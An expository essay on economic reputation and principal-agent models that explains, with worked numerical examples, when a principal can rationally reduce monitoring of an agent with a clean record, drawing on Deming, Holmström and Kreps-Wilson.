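# Reputation models in economics and the rational decline of monitoring a proven agent

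## Principals, agents and the decision to monitor

A manager who hires a new analyst reads every report he writes before it goes to a client. After a year of good reports, she reads about one in twenty. Most people who delegate work do something similar, and economists study the pattern with reputation models. In these models, one party delegates work to another, judges the other's ability or honesty from the results, and decides how closely to keep checking. The manager may be responding correctly to a year of evidence, or she may have grown careless because nothing has gone wrong.

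Her reading habits look the same either way, so answering the question also requires a standard for how much she ought to read.

In these models the manager is the principal, who delegates a task and bears the result, and the analyst is the agent, who carries it out. An agent can also be a firm or a machine. Monitoring is any costly checking of what the agent did or of its quality. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a plain-language account of the contract theory for which Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the economics prize, traces the problem between principal and agent to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect measurement. The problem arises only when both are present. In its insurance example, a fully insured driver may become careless, and the insurer cannot see every careless act. Economists call this moral hazard, the agent's temptation to act against the principal's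 interest when unobserved. The analyst faces it when he could copy last quarter's figures instead of checking them against the source.

The manager faces another difficulty before the analyst has written anything. Some analysts are careful and some are not, and she cannot tell from an interview which kind she has hired. Economists call this uncertainty adverse selection, and they call the lasting feature she cannot see, such as ability or honesty, the agent's type. The analyst's reputation is the probability she assigns, given his track record, to his being a good type. Some models instead define reputation as a belief about the current quality of the agent's work, which effort can raise or neglect can lower. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) takes this approach for cases such as a donor country and the government it funds.

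Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should move the manager's estimate. Suppose a careful analyst makes a serious fault in 2% of reports and a careless one in 8%, and the manager initially thinks her analyst is equally likely to be either. She therefore expects a fault in 5% of his reports. She reads one and finds it sound. Careful analysts produce sound reports 98% of the time and careless ones 92% of the time, so the probability that he is careful rises from 50% to 98/(98 + 92), or about 51.6%. Her expected fault rate falls from 5% to 4.9%. One sound report is weak evidence, but a long run of them can be strong evidence.

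Because the relationship lasts, the models also discount future payoffs, so a payoff counts for less the later it arrives. An analyst who discounts heavily will not work much harder today for a promotion two years off. An equilibrium is a pair of policies, one for each party, such that neither party would gain by changing policy alone. The manager reads as often as is best for her given how carefully the analyst works, and he works as carefully as is best for him given how often she reads. Commitment is the principal's power to bind herself in advance to a monitoring policy. The manager would have it if, say, the compliance department picked one report in twenty at random and made her sign off on it. Without such a device, she decides anew each morning whether to read, and the analyst knows that.

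### When a single check pays

Take one report, and leave aside anything the manager might learn for later. Let *q* be the probability of a fault, *L* the loss that reading the report would prevent if there is one, and *c* the cost of reading. She should read when

*qL* > *c*, or equivalently *q* > *c*/*L*.

With a 5% chance of a fault, a loss of 100 per fault and a reading cost of 1, reading prevents an expected loss of 5 and leaves her 4 better off. The break-even fault rate is 1%. If reading catches only 60% of faults, it prevents an average loss of 60 per fault, and the break-even rate rises to about 1.7%.

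Factories apply the same rule to the parts they buy. The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming set it out in his book *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through his examples. In one, a television maker bought circuits of which 0.015% were faulty. Testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a set with a bad one cost $30, so the break-even fault rate was 1%, as it is for the manager. The company tested every circuit anyway, which wasted almost $0.30 on each, or $17.76 on a television with sixty circuits. In another example, one in a thousand of a department store's transactions arrived with a mistake. A check cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake downstream cost $500, so the break-even rate was one in two thousand and the store did best to check every transaction.

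The least certain number in the rule is usually *L*. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts Deming's formula but notes that the cost of letting a defective part through is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The manager's loss is hard to assess for the same reason. If she estimates it at 100, she can stop reading once the fault rate falls below 1%, but if it is really 10,000, she should keep reading until the rate falls below 0.01%. One analyst does not write enough reports in a year for her to confirm a rate that low.

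If every report carries the same risk and takes the same effort to read, then under the one-period rule the manager should read all of them or none, yet she reads one in twenty. Baudin recommends roughly this all-or-none approach for purchased parts, with shipments from trusted suppliers accepted without inspection and every unit from new or distrusted suppliers inspected. Perhaps the manager reads only the reports for her largest client, in which case she is applying the rule to each report separately. But if she picks reports at random, she must have a reason that the rule leaves out.

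### Informing the principal and deterring the agent

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, distinguish an informational role of monitoring, in which the principal learns something she values, from an incentive role, in which the agent behaves better because a check may come. American aviation rules call for certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, mostly to find hazards, and a fixed schedule works well for that purpose. Restaurant hygiene inspectors tend to come unannounced, because an owner who knew the date could clean up for the visit and relax afterwards.

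A good record weakens the informational reason for monitoring. As the fault rate the manager expects drops from 5% towards 1%, reading a report prevents less harm, and she learns less from it because she already has a fair idea of what she will find. But the reason does not disappear. According to SPC for Excel, even where Deming's rule led to "no inspection", the buyer still had to inspect enough to know that the supplier's process was stable.

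*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) gives a more general account of why. In its model, the risk of infractions changes over time without the principal seeing it, and she finds infractions only by monitoring. A principal who follows the one-period rule stops monitoring whatever currently seems safe, so she can't notice when it stops being safe. This matters less if she has other sources of information, which an extension of the model allows for. A manager still learns about reports she never opened if clients complain about bad ones or a colleague speaks up. But in many delegated tasks, faults surface late or never. A company can profit from an overseas supplier for years without seeing the conditions in its factory.

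Deterrence depends on the chance of detection. In Che and colleagues' model, an agent offends when that chance is lower than his gain from offending divided by the penalty if caught. Suppose skipping the source check saves the analyst effort worth 1 and the penalty if caught is 25. He will skip it whenever the chance that the manager reads the report is below 4%. Reading one report in twenty (5%) deters him, but reading one in fifty (2%) does not. This gives the manager a reason to read one report in twenty at random, and the calculation does not depend on the analyst's track record.

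A good record can indirectly weaken the deterrent reason for monitoring by persuading her that he checks his sources even when nobody is looking. But under adequate monitoring, an analyst who is tempted to cut corners writes the same reports as a conscientious one. A year of sound work at a 5% chance of inspection is therefore good evidence of how he works at that level of monitoring, but much poorer evidence of how he would work with none.

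Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, construct an equilibrium that fully separates monitoring's two roles, disciplining an agent and learning its type. A grant administrator funds an agency that either always carries out its projects or is strategic and able to divert the money. If a first inspection does not expose diversion, funding continues with intermittent audits. These later audits keep the agency implementing its projects but reveal nothing more about its type, and a strategic agency diverts the advances that go unaudited. An administrator who valued the audits only as a source of information would therefore see no reason to keep paying for them.

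A principal who cannot commit will find it hard to keep up deterrent checks. Suppose now that all faults come from skipped work, and that each one costs 100 unless the manager catches it. If she reads 5% of the reports and the analyst never skips, every report she opens is sound, so each day she would prefer not to read any. The analyst foresees this and starts to skip, which makes reading worthwhile again. Che and colleagues use this standard inspection game as a benchmark, and in its only equilibrium both sides randomise. With these numbers, he skips the source check in 1% of reports, just enough to make reading worth its cost, and she reads 4% of them, just enough to leave him indifferent between checking and skipping.

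Her expected cost is then 1 per report, with 0.04 for reading and 0.96 for the faults she misses. Reading every report would cost her no more. If she could commit to a reading rate, she could announce one slightly above 4%, spend a little over 0.04 per report, and prevent all faults.

### The delegation ratchet and the test for bias

Some theorists define trust by the decline in checking. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) study a repeated game in which a trusting player monitors the partner every round until the partner's observed good moves outnumber the bad ones by a set threshold. The player then cooperates and checks only occasionally, with a fixed probability. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to monitoring every round and answering each move in kind.

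Perret and colleagues also include a partner designed to exploit the trusting strategy, who cooperates up to the threshold and defects from then on. At a checking rate of one in twenty, the exploiter waits twenty rounds on average for the first check and has a 36% chance of getting through twenty rounds unchecked. The trusting strategy still evolved. It saves the cost of constant checking, and when monitoring is costly, it supports more cooperation in games where the temptation to defect is strong.

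A player of this sort can withdraw trust as well as extend it. Similarly, under some industrial sampling plans, a buyer may move to reduced inspection after ten accepted lots with few enough defects, but must return to normal inspection when a later sample contains too many. Venture capital contracts also shift authority in both directions. According to the Nobel Prize account, entrepreneurs make most of the decisions while their firms do well, and investors gain decision rights when performance deteriorates.

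In a delegation ratchet, good performance brings an agent more authority and less checking, and these changes are rarely reversed. An analyst who has done well enough that only one in twenty of his reports is read also gets larger clients. If his work later becomes mediocre, he keeps the clients and the light checking, partly because hardly anyone is reading his reports.

Under the one-period rule, giving an agent more authority can remove the reason for checking him less. Suppose the year's evidence has cut the expected fault rate from 5% to 0.5%. With a loss of 100 per fault, the expected loss on an unread report is 0.5, which is less than the cost of reading it, so the manager can stop reading for faults. But if she has meanwhile moved him to work where a fault costs 1,000, the expected loss is 5, the same as on his first day.

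A ratchet may or may not reflect a bias. The decline in checking is a bias, called complacency, when the principal checks less than she would under the best policy for someone with her information and costs. That policy has to count everything a check is worth, including deterrence and what she would learn for later. A bad outcome alone does not show that she was complacent. Leaving deterrence and learning aside, if her evidence supports a fault rate of 0.5% and a loss of 100, and the one report she skipped turns out to be wrong, she was unlucky. If it supports a rate of 3% with the same loss, she was reading too little, even if nothing goes wrong all year. A principal can also check too much, as happened at the television factory.

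Researchers who study how people supervise automated systems also need such a benchmark. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* derives the best pattern of attention for operators in a flight simulation. Applying the model to earlier data undercut the view that complacency caused the poor monitoring observed there.

The best policy also depends on whether the principal can commit to it in advance. In Achim and Knoepfle's model she cannot, and when her trust is high she approves the agent's funding without inspecting. The agent knows this and makes no effort, and her trust gradually declines until she starts inspecting again. She makes no error, so she is not complacent by the test above, although she would be better off if she could commit to inspecting. The same could be true of the manager. Reminding her of the risks would then change nothing,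 since she has already weighed them correctly, but it would help if a compliance department picked reports at random and made her read them.

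## What a clean record teaches about ability

If an analyst is equally likely to make an honest mistake in every report, whether or not anyone reads it, reading his reports cannot deter mistakes. The manager then has reason to read them only to catch mistakes in the current report and to learn how often the analyst makes them.

### Counting clean checks

Call the fault rate *θ*, and suppose that at first she thinks every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An analyst with fault rate *θ* produces *n* clean reports in a row with probability (1 − *θ*)ⁿ, so after *n* clean checks she weights each possible value of *θ* by that amount. Her probability of a fault in the next report is the weighted average of *θ*:

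∫*θ*(1 − *θ*)ⁿ d*θ* ÷ ∫(1 − *θ*)ⁿ d*θ* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2).

Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced this formula, called the rule of succession, in the 18th century. It is the simplest case of the Beta-Bernoulli model, in which each observation is a yes or a no and a Beta distribution describes the belief about the rate. The distribution's two parameters work like counts of faults and clean reports already seen. The manager's flat starting belief is Beta(1, 1), as though she had seen one of each. Each new fault or clean report adds one to its count, and the expected fault rate is the fault count divided by the total.

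She therefore expects a fault rate of 50% before she reads anything, 10% after 8 clean reports, 5% after 18 and 1% after 98. With a loss of 100 per fault and a reading cost of 1, the break-even rate is 1%, so under the one-period rule she stops at *n* = 98. One fault along the way doubles the first count, so she needs 198 reports in all before her estimate falls to 1%.

The number 98 depends a good deal on the flat starting belief, which is very pessimistic. It implies that only one analyst in 99 would produce 98 clean reports in a row. Suppose she instead expects a fault rate of 5%. If her belief is Beta(1, 19), she stops after 80 clean reports. If it is Beta(5, 95), which describes a profession whose members are all much alike, she needs 400. If it is Beta(0.05, 0.95), which describes a profession where nearly everybody is either almost faultless or almost hopeless, she needs only 4, because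 a hopeless analyst would have produced a faulty report by then. With just the two kinds of analyst from the earlier example, whose fault rates were 2% and 8%, she would never stop, because no clean record can bring her estimate below 2%.

Software testers have the same problem when a program passes every test. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas that combine the results of random tests with a prior assumption about the failure probability and information about the inputs the program will receive. The manager also needs to know what kind of work lies ahead. If her 98 clean reports were all on routine accounts, she can learn little from them about how he will handle a merger.

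An estimate of 1% is also very uncertain. Starting from a flat prior, 98 clean reports leave a 37% chance that the true fault rate is above 1% and a 5% chance that it is above 3%.

### Looking ahead

The one-period rule leaves out the value of a reading for later decisions. At *n* = 98 she is indifferent today, since reading costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 1. If she reads one more report, there is a 1% chance that it has a fault. Her estimate would then rise to 2/101, or 1.98%, and each unread report would carry an expected loss of 1.98, so she would go back to reading them at a cost of 1 each. The extra reading thus has a 1% chance of saving her 0.98 on each later report, which is worth 0.0098 per report. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that each report counts for 1% less than the one before, these savings add up to about 0.97. Including the expected loss of 1 that it prevents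 today, the 99th reading is worth about 1.97 and costs 1.

All of this extra value comes from the chance of bad news, since a clean report would only confirm her plan to stop. As the record grows, bad news becomes less likely and would change her estimate less. After about 200 clean reports, a single fault would no longer make reading worthwhile. The extra checking is therefore limited. She should stop after about 140 clean reports with a discount factor of 0.99, or after 106 with a discount factor of 0.9, instead of after 98.

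Economists treat choices of this kind as bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly picks among options while still learning what they are worth. Bergemann and Välimäki survey the uses of these problems in economics in *Bandit Problems*. The central trade-off is between exploration (trying each option to find the best) and exploitation (using the one that currently looks best). For a broad class of these problems, Yu (2011) proves in *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* that if two options offer the same expected payoff today, the one the decision maker knows less about is more attractive, because they can learn more from choosing it.

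The manager's problem differs from Yu's bandits in that she learns nothing by leaving a report unread, whereas in the bandits she would learn about an uncertain option by choosing it. Reading a report is still more valuable when she knows less about the analyst. Suppose two analysts each have an expected fault rate of 1%, but her belief is Beta(1, 99) for the newer one and Beta(10, 990) for the veteran. A fault would raise her estimate to 1.98% for the newer analyst but only to 1.10% for the veteran, so the information from one more reading is worth about ten times as much money for the newer analyst.

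### Beliefs that freeze

If faults come to light only through the manager's checks, and she stops reading an analyst's work when her estimate is 1%, the estimate stays at 1% whatever he does. Under the one-period rule, there was a 37% chance that she should have kept reading. Looking ahead with a discount factor of 0.99 cuts that chance to about 24%, but under either rule she never finds out whether stopping was a mistake. With a loss of 100 per fault, the mistake usually does little harm, but it would do much more if the loss were very large.

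This kind of freezing can be part of the best policy. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, study a decision maker who can give up some reward now for information that may raise later rewards, over an infinite future with discounting. Under general conditions her beliefs settle down, but not necessarily on the truth. The optimal policy leads to complete learning in some cases and incomplete learning in others.

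*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that wrong beliefs can persist even when data keep arriving. In one example, a seller sets a price, observes noisy demand and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose average demand at price *x* is 100 − *x*, but the seller believes it is 150 − 3*x*. He charges 25 because he believes that price maximises revenue, and he expects to sell 75 units. He does sell 75 on average, so he sees no reason to change his belief. A price of 50 would raise his average revenue from 1,875 to 2,500.

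A seller who cares about the future has a reason to try other prices. But a small price change teaches him very little about the slope of demand, and as his beliefs firm up, the value of that information becomes too small to keep him experimenting. Kaji's team prove that for every discount factor below one, a seller who starts close enough to such a wrong belief, and holds it firmly enough, stays near it with probability arbitrarily close to one. Under their conditions, only an infinitely patient decision maker has reason to learn the whole truth.

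Kaji and colleagues assume that all the relevant evidence comes from the decision maker's own choices, and note that outside data or mandated experiments could change the result. The manager would get such evidence from client complaints or the compliance department's random picks.

She could also randomise. Computer scientists use the term *apple tasting* for a sorting task in which the learner gets no feedback on the items it lets through. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) studies a method for these tasks called Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a value at random from its current belief and acts as though that value were true. Using this method, the manager would draw a fault rate before each report and read the report if the draw was above 1%. She would still read 37% of reports after 98 clean checks, and 5% after 297. Her reading rate would keep falling but never reach zero,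 so she would never stop learning about the agent. This gives her a reason to read at random even when there is nobody to deter. But the method is more thorough than a principal who discounts the future would want. In the setting that Kaji's team analyse, a strategy with any chance of finding the full truth is not optimal for almost all true values.

### Holmström's model of career concerns

So far the analyst's results have depended only on his ability, but usually they also depend on how hard he works. An ambitious analyst knows that other people will judge his ability by his results. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that this concern for reputation often makes explicit incentives unnecessary, since a manager who shirks damages his own market value. Holmström (1999) modeled the argument in *Managerial Incentive Problems* and found that it holds only under narrow assumptions.

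Put the analyst in a competitive labour market, where the principal is every firm that might employ him. His output in period *t* is

*y*ₜ = *η* + *a*ₜ + *ε*ₜ,

where *η* is his ability, *a*ₜ is his effort and *ε*ₜ is noise. The market sees output but not its three parts. Nobody knows *η* at the start, including the analyst, and everyone shares a normally distributed belief about it with mean *m*₁ and precision *h*₁. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a more certain belief has a higher precision.) The noise is also normal, with mean zero and precision *p*. Effort costs the analyst *g*(*a*ₜ), and an extra unit costs him more the harder he already works.

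Employers cannot tie the agent's pay to his output. They compete for him by paying in advance what they expect him to produce, so his wage equals their current estimate of his ability plus the effort they expect from him. If he worked for only one period, he would make no effort, because he would already have been paid. He would also make no effort if everyone knew his ability, since his output would then have no effect on later wages.

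The market can work out how much effort an analyst at his stage will choose, so it subtracts that amount from his output. What remains, *z*ₜ, is ability plus noise. The new estimate of ability is an average of the old estimate and the new result, weighted by precision:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = (*h*ₜ*m*ₜ + *pz*ₜ)/(*h*ₜ + *p*), with *h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + *p*.

The newest result therefore gets a weight of *p*/(*h*ₜ + *p*), and because *h*ₜ grows by *p* every period, the weight shrinks over time. If the initial belief and the noise are equally precise, the first result gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the tenth 1/11. A first result ten points better than expected raises the estimate by five points, while a tenth result that beats expectations by the same amount raises it by less than one.

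The analyst chooses his effort with these weights in mind. One more unit of effort today raises today's output by one, and the market, which does not see the extra effort, credits part of it to ability. The estimate in every later period *s* is then higher by *p*/*h*ₛ, and so is the wage. He works up to the point where the cost of a little more effort equals the discounted sum of these raises:

*g*′(*a*ₜ) = *β*(*p*/*h*ₜ₊₁) + *β*²(*p*/*h*ₜ₊₂) + *β*³(*p*/*h*ₜ₊₃) + …,

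where *β* is his discount factor. This is the first-order condition as corrected by Sander Heinsalu. In Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, the sum starts one period later than in the original, because an employer who pays in advance cannot reward today's effort today.

For a numerical example, suppose the two precisions are equal, *β* is 0.9, and the disutility of effort is *g*(*a*) = *a*²/2, so that *g*′(*a*) = *a*. Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, so the efficient level of effort is 1.

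| Result | Weight in the new estimate | Share of the original variance it removes | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.56 |
| 2nd | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1.23 |
| 3rd | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1.04 |
| 5th | 1/6 | 1/30 | 0.80 |
| 10th | 1/11 | 1/110 | 0.53 |

The third column better measures what a principal gains by monitoring, and it falls faster than the weight. The first result removes half of the uncertainty about the agent's ability, and the tenth removes less than a hundredth. If monitoring costs anything, a principal who wants only to know the agent's ability would eventually do better to stop.

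The analyst's effort falls for the same reason. In his first three years he works harder than is efficient, because the market is still uncertain about his ability, and from the fourth year he works less than is efficient. By the fiftieth year his effort is down to about 0.15 and still falling towards zero, because the market has little left to learn about him. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, derives the same forces in a two-period version, where effort rises with the uncertainty about ability and falls as output gets noisier.

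The market isn't fooled by this effort, because it expects the effort and subtracts it. Holmström compares the analyst's position to a rat race, because an analyst who did less than the market expects would be judged less able. But a less sophisticated principal could be fooled. Between the first year and the tenth, the analyst's expected output drops by about one unit with no change in his ability. A manager who attributed his early results entirely to talent would expect too much of him later, just when his long record had persuaded her that she could stop monitoring him.

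Heinsalu also notes that effort goes to zero only if even the first bit of it is unpleasant. If the analyst doesn't mind working up to some level, his effort falls to that level and stays there. Heinsalu finds that the original results still hold qualitatively if the first bit of effort is unpleasant and the cost of effort meets some further assumptions.

The model rules out pay for results, so it doesn't show how bonuses and career concerns would work together. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) includes a two-period version with both. A first employer offers bonuses, the worker privately learns his own and decides whether to work, and a second employer then makes offers based on the first project's outcome.

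### Ability that keeps changing

Incentives fade in the basic model because the market eventually learns all there is to know. Holmström's remedy is to let ability drift, so that next period's ability equals this period's plus a random shock with mean zero. Analysts pick up new skills, and old ones go out of date. Each result still adds information, but each shock takes some away, and in time the two balance. From then on the newest result always gets the same weight, *w*, which solves

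*w*²/(1 − *w*) = *r*,

where *r* is the variance of the ability shocks divided by the variance of the noise in output.

Even a small drift in ability keeps results informative. If *r* is 1/90, a typical yearly change in ability is about a tenth of the typical noise in a year's output, and the newest result keeps a weight of 1/10 however long the record grows. The analyst's effort settles where *g*′(*a*) = *βw*/(1 − *β*(1 − *w*)). With the same effort cost and *β* at 0.9, effort is 0.47, a little under half the efficient level. If *β* is 0.99, effort is 0.91, and as *β* approaches one, effort approaches the efficient level, however small the drift. Discounting holds effort down because the analyst works now but receives the higher wages slowly.

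Holmström thinks the market usually knows less about young workers than it will later, in which case their effort starts high and declines to the steady level. He cites a 1981 study by James Medoff and Katharine Abraham in which younger workers tended to be more productive than older ones in the same kind of job, though he grants the evidence was not overwhelming.

Drift matters to anyone deciding whether to keep checking, because knowledge of the analyst goes stale. Suppose *r* is 1/90 and the manager, having reached the steady state, stops checking for ten years. Her best guess of his ability doesn't change, but its variance doubles, and the next result she sees deserves a weight of 2/11 instead of 1/10. Checking becomes more valuable the longer she goes without it. Che and colleagues' principal, who faces a changing risk of infractions, has a similar reason to keep monitoring. The manager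 who stopped at 98 clean reports could stop for good only because she assumed the fault rate was fixed.

### Records without failures

An analyst can also keep his record clean by avoiding work that might spoil it. In the second half of his paper, Holmström turns from effort to risk. He models a manager who privately sees which investment projects are available and proposes at most one to his firm. The firm raises its estimate of his talent if the project succeeds and lowers it if the project fails.

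Suppose there is an even chance that a manager is talented, and that a project succeeds 80% of the time under a talented manager and 40% of the time under an untalented one. It then succeeds 60% of the time overall. Success raises the probability that he is talented to two-thirds and failure lowers it to one-quarter. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these average to one-half, the same as before the project. Holmström shows that, in general, a fair test of talent cannot raise a person's expected reputation. If the manager's future wage is proportional to his reputation and he dislikes risk, investing exposes him to risk without raising his expected wage. He would rather report that he found no worthwhile project, which nobody can disprove. If he has to propose something, he prefers a project whose failure he could blame on outside events.

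In another example, the firm cannot verify what the manager knows about a project's chances of success. Even a risk-neutral manager then becomes too cautious, because the firm judges him against the average project that managers pursue, and a marginal project falls below that average. When the firm adjusts its expectations to his caution, he becomes more cautious still, and in the only equilibrium nobody invests.

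Holmström notes several things that could soften these results, such as rewards that rise steeply with talent, or managers who know they are better than the firm thinks and take risks to prove it. Someone reading a track record should still ask what the agent turned down, because ninety-eight clean reports from an analyst who picked his own assignments are weaker evidence than the formula 1/(*n* + 2) implies.

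### Who pays for looking

In Holmström's model, everyone sees each year's output for free, and nobody chooses how much to monitor. The model explains why another observation is worth little when an agent's ability is already well known, and why it is worth more when ability drifts. Finding the point at which to stop monitoring requires adding a monitoring cost, as in the case of the manager's 98 reports.

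*Dynamic Test Design* (2026) models a principal who has an agent on probation. At each moment she hires him, fires him or continues the probation. If she continues, she decides how intensively to look for conclusive evidence that he is good and for conclusive evidence that he is bad. Looking only for proof that he is good lets her recognise good agents sooner but leaves bad ones waiting, and looking only for proof that he is bad has the opposite effect. She hires him without further testing once she is confident enough that he is good, and fires him once she is confident enough that he is bad. The agent can spend effort on manipulating the evidence, so a principal who reads his record has to allow for bad agents who imitate good ones.

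## Reputation games and whether good conduct lasts

An analyst who would happily cut corners may still do careful work for years because it earns him trust, which brings better accounts. During that time, his record looks the same as an honest analyst's. Economists use reputation games to work out how long an agent benefits from such imitation and what a principal can learn from a record that may be an imitator's. They solved the first of these games for a firm that wanted to appear aggressive, and most of the solution also applies to an agent who wants to appear honest.

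### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the game theorist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson give the chain a payoff of more than 1 if the rival stays away, 0 if the chain shares and −1 if it fights. The rival gets 0 if it stays away, *b* if the chain shares and *b* − 1 if the chain fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1.

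In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to scare off, so it will share the market, and the last rival will enter whatever happened before. A price war in the second-last town therefore achieves nothing, so the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every rival enters and the chain never fights, even though fighting the first few rivals seems an obvious way to scare off the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, note how strange this is, since a rival that had watched the chain fight everybody so far would still expect it to share the next market.

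The same reasoning rules out trust between a manager and an analyst if both know the analyst will leave after ten accounts. He would cheat on the tenth, so she won't give it to him. Good conduct on the ninth then gains him nothing, so he would cheat on that too, and she won't give it to him either, and so on back to the first.

Kreps and Wilson resolve the paradox by assuming the rivals see a small chance that the chain is fierce, meaning that it profits from price wars or enjoys them. A chain that shares even once shows that it is ordinary, and every later rival enters. An ordinary chain therefore fights to keep the rivals unsure, and they stay away because they expect it to fight. If *b* is one-half, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fierce chain keeps out every rival while more than ten towns remain.

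Milgrom and Roberts independently reached the same result with a different kind of doubt. In their model, rivals suspect that the chain may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. They also find that a reputation is worth more to a firm that can use it more often. As a real example, they cite shipping lines that sent "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, though they admit it is hard to know whether the lines meant to deter anyone else. Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the result can hold with even less doubt. Every rival may know the chain is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it.

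### The same game with a manager and an analyst

Suppose the manager gains *G* if she hands over an account and the analyst handles it honestly, and loses *L* if he betrays her. If she keeps the account herself, she gains and loses nothing. She should hand it over when the probability of honest conduct is at least

*q* = *L*/(*L* + *G*).

This is the one-period rule for reading reports, restated so that *q* is the level of confidence she needs instead of the probability of a fault. Leaving a report unread gains her 1 if it is sound and loses her a net 99 if it is not, so *q* is 0.99, which matches the break-even fault rate of 1%.

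The analyst is one of two types. A committed analyst is always honest. An opportunist earns 1 from an account he handles honestly, 2 from one he betrays, and nothing from one he never gets. After each account the manager finds out what he did. If he betrayed her, she knows he is an opportunist and never trusts him again. Let *p* be his reputation, the probability that he is committed.

With one account left, an opportunist will betray her, so she hands it over only if *p* is at least *q*.

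Now suppose two accounts are left and *p* is below *q*. If an opportunist were certain to behave on the first, she would learn nothing from his good conduct and would keep the second account, so he would have no reason to behave. If he were certain to betray her on the first, good conduct would prove that an analyst was committed. She would then be certain to hand over the second account, so an opportunist would do better to behave on the first and betray her on the second. He therefore has to randomise. In equilibrium he behaves just often enough that one honest account raises his reputation to exactly *q*, where she is willing to randomise too.

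By Bayes' rule, his reputation after an honest account is *p* divided by the total probability *h* that he would be honest, counting both types. Setting *p*/*h* equal to *q* gives *h* = *p*/*q*. She hands over the first account if *h* is at least *q*, which means that *p* must be at least *q*². With three accounts left, one honest account has to lift his reputation to *q*², and the same steps give *q*³. With *n* accounts left, she trusts him if

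*p* ≥ *q*ⁿ.

An opportunist is certain to behave well as long as *p* is at least *q*ⁿ⁻¹, and randomises when *p* is lower. Kreps and Wilson find the same cutoff for the chain store, with *b* in place of *q*.

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, *q* is 0.9. For a single account, the manager needs to be 90% sure that the analyst is committed. For the first of ten accounts, she needs to be only about 35% sure (0.9¹⁰). But an opportunist with a 35% reputation is below 0.9⁹, or about 39%, and so starts to randomise on the first account.

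| Accounts left | Reputation | Chance that an opportunist behaves | Chance of honest conduct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 85% | 90% |
| 9 | 39% | 84% | 90% |
| 6 | 53% | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 63% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 90% |

As an analyst stays honest, his reputation climbs from 35% to 90%, but the manager's risk on each account stays at about 10% because two effects cancel. A longer clean record makes it less likely that he is an opportunist. It also leaves fewer accounts to come, which makes an opportunist who has lasted this long more likely to betray her on the next one.

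A reputation of 35% is barely enough to start the relationship. After the first account, the manager has to randomise too. With these payoffs, she hands over each further account with probability one-half, which leaves an opportunist indifferent between behaving and betraying her. If she withholds one, she learns nothing about him while the reputation she requires keeps rising, so she never trusts him again. Even a committed analyst therefore has only a 1 in 512 chance of getting all ten accounts.

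A chain store with a weak reputation can improve it by fighting a rival that tests it. But an analyst whose reputation is below the cutoff gets no accounts, so he cannot show that he is honest.

### What forty clean accounts show

If the same analyst has fifty accounts, an opportunist behaves well with certainty on the first forty, and the last ten go as in the table. After forty clean accounts his reputation is still exactly 35%, because both types would have produced the same record. The manager was still right to trust him, because even an opportunist behaves well while he has enough future business to protect.

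If the fault rate were fixed, she would have learned a great deal from forty clean results. After 49 clean accounts, Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of a fault on the fiftieth at 1/51, or about 2%, but in the game the chance is 10%.

If enough accounts remain, she can trust the analyst even when he is very unlikely to be committed. With 44 accounts to go, a 1% chance is enough. But this requires him to be patient. If he values the next account at less than half as much as the current one, he betrays her at the first opportunity, so she again needs a 90% chance that he is committed before she trusts him. Kreps and Wilson find a similar result for a chain that discounts the future heavily. The calculation also assumes that *L* is the same for every account, so an opportunist gains nothing by waiting for a larger one.

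Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they favored their result by assuming that a single slip destroys a reputation, which is part of what makes the reputation so valuable. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing the right small doubt to start with, and game theory has no rule for choosing it. This is a practical problem for the manager, who needs a basis for the 35% figure and cannot get it from the first forty accounts.

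A principal who watches results closely can face the same trouble. In *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021), an investor follows a startup's noisy performance reports and can withdraw when an opportunity arises. A viable startup performs well without trying, and an unviable one can match it at a cost. If it is patient enough, the unviable startup spends nothing when its reputation is very good or very bad, and spends most when the investor is about to withdraw. As a startup's reputation declines from a high level, its expected performance therefore first falls and then rises again, peaking at the point where the investor would withdraw. The paper mentions Theranos, Luckin Coffee and WeWork as companies that reported impressive figures shortly before investors pulled out.

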